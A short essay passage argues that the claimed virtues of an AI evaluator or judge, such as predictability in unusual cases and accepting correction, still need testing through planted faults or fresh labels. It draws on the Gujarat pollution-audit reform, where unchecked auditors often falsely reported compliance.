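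The argument depends on the difference between testing whether an agent has broken a stated rule and deciding what the rule should mean in a case its writers didn't foresee. People can compare test results with the rule, but nobody has an answer key for the unforeseen case, so a demand for verified answers there can't be met. People need the evaluator to use sensible discretion instead. The proposed conditions are that it can handle cases the rules leave open, behaves predictably in unusual ones, and accepts correction when people find an error.

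This view is right that every chain of checks stops at something unverified, and that the conditions an evaluator works under can matter more than the evaluator. The Gujarat auditors became more truthful when their conditions changed. The view is also right about rules, because if a committee has never decided whether a booking application should let a funeral displace a chess club, no set of labelled examples can establish whether the judge's answer is correct.

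But the proposed conditions are claims about how an evaluator behaves, and someone has to test them. To learn whether a judge is predictable in unusual cases, the committee has to give it unusual cases and compare its verdicts. Being able to correct a judge is useful only if somebody notices its errors, and that takes planted faults, fresh labels or some other check.

Gujarat's old system also had conditions that should have made delegation safe: qualified auditors, limits on how long they could serve one plant, and severe penalties for false reports. But hardly anyone checked the readings, and almost three in ten audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. The reform changed who chose and paid the auditors, and sent someone back to repeat a fifth of the readings.
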